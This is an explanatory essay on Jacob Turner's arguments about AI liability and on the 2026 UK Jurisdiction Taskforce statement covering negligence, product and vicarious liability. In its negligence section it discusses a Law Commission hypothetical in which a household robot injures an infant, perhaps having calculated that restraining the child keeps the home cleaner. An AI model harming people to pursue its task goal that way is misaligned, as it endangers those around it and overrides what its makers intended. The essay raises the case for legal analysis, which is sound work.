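Turner's case is stronger if the car learned to steer from a huge collection of recorded driving, because then no engineer set a multiplier to decide whether the passenger's life should count for more. But the engineers can still put the car through simulated collisions before they sell it. If it keeps sacrificing children in these tests and they sell it anyway, they have accepted that behaviour. If they sell it without running the tests, they have chosen not to find out whether it does this.

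Governments can also decide some of these questions in advance. Turner cites guidance from Germany's transport ministry, whose ethics commission said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. The tests and rules together will still miss some situations, because nobody can simulate every street. Turner adds that a car that keeps learning may change how it handles these trade-offs. In those cases it is fair to say the machine made a choice no person made, but they are much rarer than the phrase "AI makes moral choices" suggests.

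Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured and cannot refuse on the ground that the car was to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. Turner thinks this solves half the problem. Victims no longer have to resolve questions of causation, but in his view Parliament has put off deciding whether the manufacturer, the designer of the AI or the person in the car should ultimately bear the loss.

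The Act's liability rules came into force in April 2021. They applied only to vehicles that the transport secretary had listed as able to drive themselves, and the list was still empty when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The newer Act keeps the insurer's duty to pay but replaces the list with an authorisation system that makes a company answer to regulators for how each authorised vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have this system fully working in the second half of 2027. Insurers will still have to use the ordinary law to recover what they pay, which leaves real uncertainty, though mostly between companies that can afford lawyers.

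### Making the machine a legal person

If the problem is that AI acts but the law cannot hold it responsible, one solution is to make AI a legal person. Turner thinks lawmakers should seriously consider this, but stresses that it would not mean treating AI as human. He describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and a fiction that societies use for their own purposes. An AI system with legal personality could own assets, and an injured person could sue it and collect from those assets. In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have a status of this kind.

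Companies are the obvious precedent for giving robots legal personality. Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in his foreword to Turner's book that the argument for doing so has "real logical attraction". He observed that a company can act only through human beings, while AI will be able to act on its own initiative. If the law can treat a company as a person, it seems odd to refuse the same status to something that can act for itself.

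The threat of a fine influences a company because its directors and shareholders do not want to lose money, and this fact can also be used to argue against legal personality for AI. In his notes, Turner names Joanna Bryson, an expert on AI and ethics, as a vocal critic of the idea. Bryson (2019) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI leaves the foundations of law unchanged, because law works by persuading humans to behave in ways that keep humans secure. A fine on a machine persuades nobody unless a human feels the loss. If the machine's owners put few assets in its name, they may escape the loss while the victim goes unpaid. Turner also points in his notes to company law, under which courts can in narrow circumstances look behind a company to the people who control it.

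In 2019, Turner predicted a lot of movement on legal personality for AI over the next five to ten years. He expected a small jurisdiction such as Singapore or the British Virgin Islands to grant it first, and others to follow to avoid losing business. That has not happened so far, and *Operational Agency* (2026) still describes AI as property, with no rights, duties or direct liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that some supporters of AI personality see it, as Turner does, as a way to close gaps in accountability.

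Others think the law can recognise that AI acts, without making it a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attributing their actions to identifiable human principals, the people on whose behalf the systems act. This would remove much of Turner's difficulty over things and persons, but perhaps not all of it, because attribution may have limits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that under agency law a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. If courts applied that rule to machines, attribution would fail in the cases where the machine had acted most independently.

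### Courts or legislatures

The main alternative to Turner's programme is the incremental approach, in which courts and legislatures fit AI into existing law step by step. Dent-Spargo, reviewing *Robot Rules*, found Turner's case against the incremental approach convincing, but complained that after an early rebuttal Turner gives no further arguments in favour of that approach. Several of the more basic objections do not mention Turner, and some are older than his book.

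The technology ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that technology does not create a gap in responsibility by itself. People decide how to design a system, whether to release it, and who will answer for it. If they release a system whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, society can hold them responsible for releasing it. On this view, AlphaGo's surprising move does not help a court decide who should pay, because unpredictability is one of the risks its makers took on.

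*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) makes a cruder version of the argument, aimed at what it calls "GenAI exceptionalism". It treats bots as tools that do only what the companies deploying them programmed them to do. That is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo's 37th move, which nobody programmed. But the paper's conclusion that the deploying company stays liable does not depend on this premise. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot had told a customer by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for the information on its own website, without needing any new law on AI.

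Turner's answer to the incremental approach is mostly about who should make policy. He argues that test cases are rarely a good way to make it, especially on difficult ethical questions, and that a series of them may leave the law haphazard and contradictory. This argument has some merit, because courts deal with whichever disputes people bring, usually after somebody has suffered harm, and the Air Canada ruling is little help in deciding a case about a car or a hospital program. Turner also fears that if courts simply make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), some will keep useful systems off the market.

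None of this requires AI to be unlike every earlier technology. Legislatures have often acted where judges were slow, including on cars and medicines, which nobody thought of as agents. Turner also accepts that the new rules could come "by amendment to existing laws". Parliament took that approach to car insurance in 2018, and most incrementalists would support it.

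## The 2026 UK statement on AI harms that Turner helped to write

Eight years after *Robot Rules* called for new laws on AI, Turner and five other barristers concluded that English law can already deal with most of the harm AI causes by accident. They drafted the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The taskforce, a group of legal and technology experts backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, explains how existing law probably applies to a new technology before many cases have reached court. Its statements are not binding, but according to Fountain Court Chambers, English courts have cited and followed its earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency.

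Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that work on the statement began in December 2024. The taskforce consulted on a draft from 14 January to 13 February 2026. Matthew Lavy led the drafting team, whose other members were Turner, Isabel Barter, Lucy McCormick, Richard Munden and Iain Munro.

The Legal Statement covers only private law, and only unintended harm. It leaves out competition claims, data protection, public authorities' use of AI and contracts made by AI. It also leaves out intellectual property, including the question about AI inventions that Turner argued in the Supreme Court.

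### A definition without evaluation

The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous". In the January draft, "autonomous" meant able to produce outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The drafters associate autonomy with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control.

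The statement's term "technology" covers much the same things as Turner's "non-natural entity". Instead of his "choices", it refers to outputs that nobody fixed in advance, which is broader. A language model that writes a poem clearly produces such an output, so there is no need to argue about whether it chose anything.

The statement omits "evaluative process", the part of Turner's definition that concerns how a machine reaches its result. Its test instead concerns how well people can predict, understand and control the machine. The drafters also considered adaptiveness, which Turner had included in his later practice note. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that they left it out because any legal problem it caused would already arise from autonomy.

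Turner's definition and the drafters' would classify some borderline machines differently. The clinic's points program, which adds up fixed scores for a patient's symptoms, is arguably AI under Turner's definition but not under the drafters', because its designers settled every result in advance and anyone with the list of scores can work out the result. The same is probably true of a bank's credit formula with six weights learned from data, if the bank publishes the weights.

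Turner excludes a program that buys things at random, but the statement might include it, because nobody determines its outputs in advance or can predict them. The program does not reason at all, however, so it is doubtful whether it has opaque reasoning. The traditional chess program, which Turner counts as AI, is a hard case under the statement because its programmers cannot foresee its moves but can trace each one back through the scores.

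These cases matter less than they would in a statute, because the Legal Statement attaches no special duties to AI. If the clinic's program sends a patient home by mistake, the patient can sue in negligence whether or not the program is AI. Turner needed a definition to settle which machines new rules would cover, while the drafters only had to identify the feature that made lawyers unsure about the existing rules.

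### Negligence and the household robot

The drafters expect contracts to settle most disputes between the companies that build, sell and use AI. An injured stranger usually has no contract and has to sue in negligence. The stranger must then prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

In the abstract of his third chapter, Turner argues that each existing set of liability rules is hard to apply to AI because AI can act independently and unforeseeably. For negligence, part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Abbott had proposed that courts judge some computers' actions much as they judge a person's, and eventually measure them against a "reasonable computer". Turner replied in his notes that this would first require, at least, agreed technical standards.

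The drafters, whom Abbott advised, avoid the problem by having courts judge those who develop and use AI. A court would consider whether a developer tested the system properly, whether a hospital chose a suitable one, and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all. On this approach, the drafters see "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply to AI (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026).

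The approach is hardest to apply when a machine does harm although everyone involved seems to have behaved sensibly. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, worked through an example in *AI and the Law* (2025). A household robot cleans and does minor repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, followed every applicable standard, and ran an enormous number of tests in which it harmed nobody. In one home, it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody knows why. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

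The infant's family would have to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. They might argue that the maker should have trained the robot on more pictures of crawling infants. That training would have helped if the robot mistook the infant for rubbish, but not if it recognised the infant and decided to restrain it. While the reason for the robot's action is unknown, the family may be unable to prove that better training would have prevented the injury.

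The taskforce's drafters think courts can cope with such gaps in the evidence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes how experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards, and how a court could draw inferences in the family's favour if the maker had failed to keep records. The final text also discusses cases in which several parties were careless but no single party's carelessness was enough to cause the injury. The family might then need to prove only that a defendant's carelessness materially contributed to the injury.

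The maker might also argue, following Turner's suggestion, that the robot's own decision was an intervening cause. In the January draft, the drafters compared AI that learns new behaviour to a natural disaster that eclipses the defendant's fault. According to HSF Kramer, they expected courts to be slow to accept the comparison, partly because the law favours finding somebody liable when a person has suffered harm. The argument looks weak in the robot's case anyway, because the Law Commission describes an intervening cause as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct, and this robot was doing the cleaning its maker built it to do.

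The maker could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury, given all those successful tests. But only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In a 1963 case, workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

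Similarly, anyone can foresee that a machine moving around the same floor as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable. Suppose the chance of an injury is one in a billion each time a robot cleans. If a million homes use one every day, someone will be injured about once every three years. Any one family can reasonably ignore that risk, but the maker should expect an injury eventually.

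The Law Commission sees a possible difficulty in this reasoning. If "unexpected outcomes are expected" with AI, perhaps every harm it causes is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer helps courts distinguish between cases. More would then depend on whether the defendant was careless.

The robot's maker has its best defence here. In his notes, Turner cites *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. The club knew that a ball could occasionally reach the road, but the House of Lords held that the risk was so small that it was not careless to keep playing. If the robot's maker took every reasonable precaution, it did not breach its duty, and the family's negligence claim would fail even though the injury was foreseeable.

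The family would then have nobody to hold liable in negligence for a serious injury, which looks like the liability gap that worried Turner. The Law Commission points out that such gaps need not be unique to AI. The woman hit by the cricket ball received no compensation either. In the Commission's view, the important question is whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory, given the reasons for imposing liability.

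The drafters were firmer about autonomous machines in general. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), they think it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reads the final text as meaning that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Turner had suggested that greater independence could make a developer less likely to be liable.

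Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes the "kind" of act. "Injuring a child while cleaning" is easy to foresee, but "restraining a child to keep the carpet clean" is not. The 1963 case suggests that courts will often choose the broader description, which favours the family. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the robot's maker has a better argument against liability, because people can use its model in many ways. The drafters consider such developers unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. According to A&O Shearman, they also accept that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for the most autonomous systems unless the law develops.

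### Defective products

The careful maker of the robot may still have to pay under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act makes producers strictly liable if a defective product causes death, injury or damage to private property. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The family would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but they would not have to identify the technical flaw. They would have a good argument that people are entitled to expect a cleaning robot not to injure infants. The maker might use a defence the Act allows, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

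Turner examined the 1985 European directive behind the Act, under which a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later. He thought this rule might be reasonable for traditional products but was ill-suited to software, since people rightly expect updates and fixes. He said the problem was not unique to AI but mattered more for programs that learn. He also discussed whether software counts as a product. His notes include US cases on written information, including one in which a court held the publisher of a faulty aircraft landing procedure strictly liable.

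The drafters think the Act probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A family may therefore have a claim without proving fault if their robot injures an infant, but probably not if their medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. The drafters say that if no one is at fault and no contract provides otherwise, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears it.

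Product liability law may be hard to apply even to physical products. In the January draft's example, a fridge catches fire and burns down a house, and the owner only has to show that the fridge was defective, whether the fault lay in its AI or in a capacitor. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, replied that the draft was misleading about product liability, because AI will make it harder to identify the right defendant.

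The EU dealt with the software problem through its 2024 product liability directive, which extends the meaning of "product" to software and AI systems, though Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, expects the complexities to cause difficulty and even confusion. In England, the Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act. This supports Turner's view that some gaps need legislation, since there is a limit to how broadly judges can interpret the word "goods". It gives less support to his view that AI needs rules of its own, because Parliament could extend the Act to all software without defining AI.

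### Machines as employees

Under vicarious liability, employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. In his notes, Turner connects this with the Roman law of slavery, which treated slaves as property even though they could act for their owners. He also cites a 2016 Supreme Court decision that held a supermarket liable after one of its petrol station attendants assaulted a customer. The tension Turner sees between treating AI as a thing and treating it as a person is especially clear here, because vicarious liability depends on somebody else having committed a wrong.

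The drafters treat AI as a thing. Since it is not a legal person, it cannot commit a wrong, and nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

If a supermarket's human security guard attacks a customer, the supermarket may have to pay even if it chose and trained the guard well. If the guard is a robot, the customer has to prove that someone was careless or that the robot was defective. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026), an article on the draft, identified a possible gap in the law where neither the AI nor its operator can be liable.

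The final text narrows the gap a little by discussing duties that an organisation cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe. If an NHS trust uses another company's diagnostic tool and a fault in it harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. It could then try to recover money from the developer. Employers owe a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. These duties protect patients and employees, but they would not usually help the supermarket's customer.

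### Whether the statement contradicts the book

Lavy told the Law Society Gazette that the drafters "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". Much of Turner's book is about what the law should be. He could believe, without contradiction, that most victims would win under the present law and that Parliament should still change it. The Legal Statement is a joint text, so no single sentence in it shows what Turner thinks. He discussed the draft on the Law Pod UK podcast in April 2026. The episode covered liability, causation and other legal hurdles, according to Inner Temple Library's *AI and its impact on private law, liability, causation, proximity* (2026).

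The drafters agree with Turner that AI's autonomy is new. Mishcon de Reya quotes them as saying that English private law has never before had to deal with autonomy "other than in humans". But Turner also claimed that AI makes each set of existing liability rules difficult to apply, while the drafters found no practical difficulty in many cases and expected "true novelty" to be rare. Both claims are about the law as it stood, so the difference between describing the law and reforming it does not explain the disagreement.

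Lavy and Turner disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Lavy stressed that "in the real world there's a user" whose decision to deploy the AI usually causes the harm. Turner was more concerned with systems whose actions are far removed from any such decision. The drafters admit that those systems are harder cases, so the disagreement is largely about how common such systems are. The disagreement may become more serious as companies give AI agents longer tasks with less supervision.

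The drafters also see the common law's ability to adapt as a reason for confidence, whereas Turner feared that judges would stretch old rules too far. One of their examples is *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers who developed cancer from asbestos after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could prove which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had increased the risk. The drafters think courts might do something similar when nobody can find out why an AI system acted as it did.

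The aftermath of *Fairchild* gives Turner some support. In 2006 the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its own share of the risk, and Parliament reversed that decision for this cancer within three months. The judges in *Fairchild* had found a remedy that the old rules did not provide, but legislators still had to decide who would bear the cost.

The taskforce has a reason to emphasise certainty, because it exists to promote English law and Vos argues that businesses will choose legal systems that make liability clear. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found that the law in England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" against the harms AI assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. Few cases have reached the courts, and Lavy accepts that certainty about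 causation may have to wait until more do.
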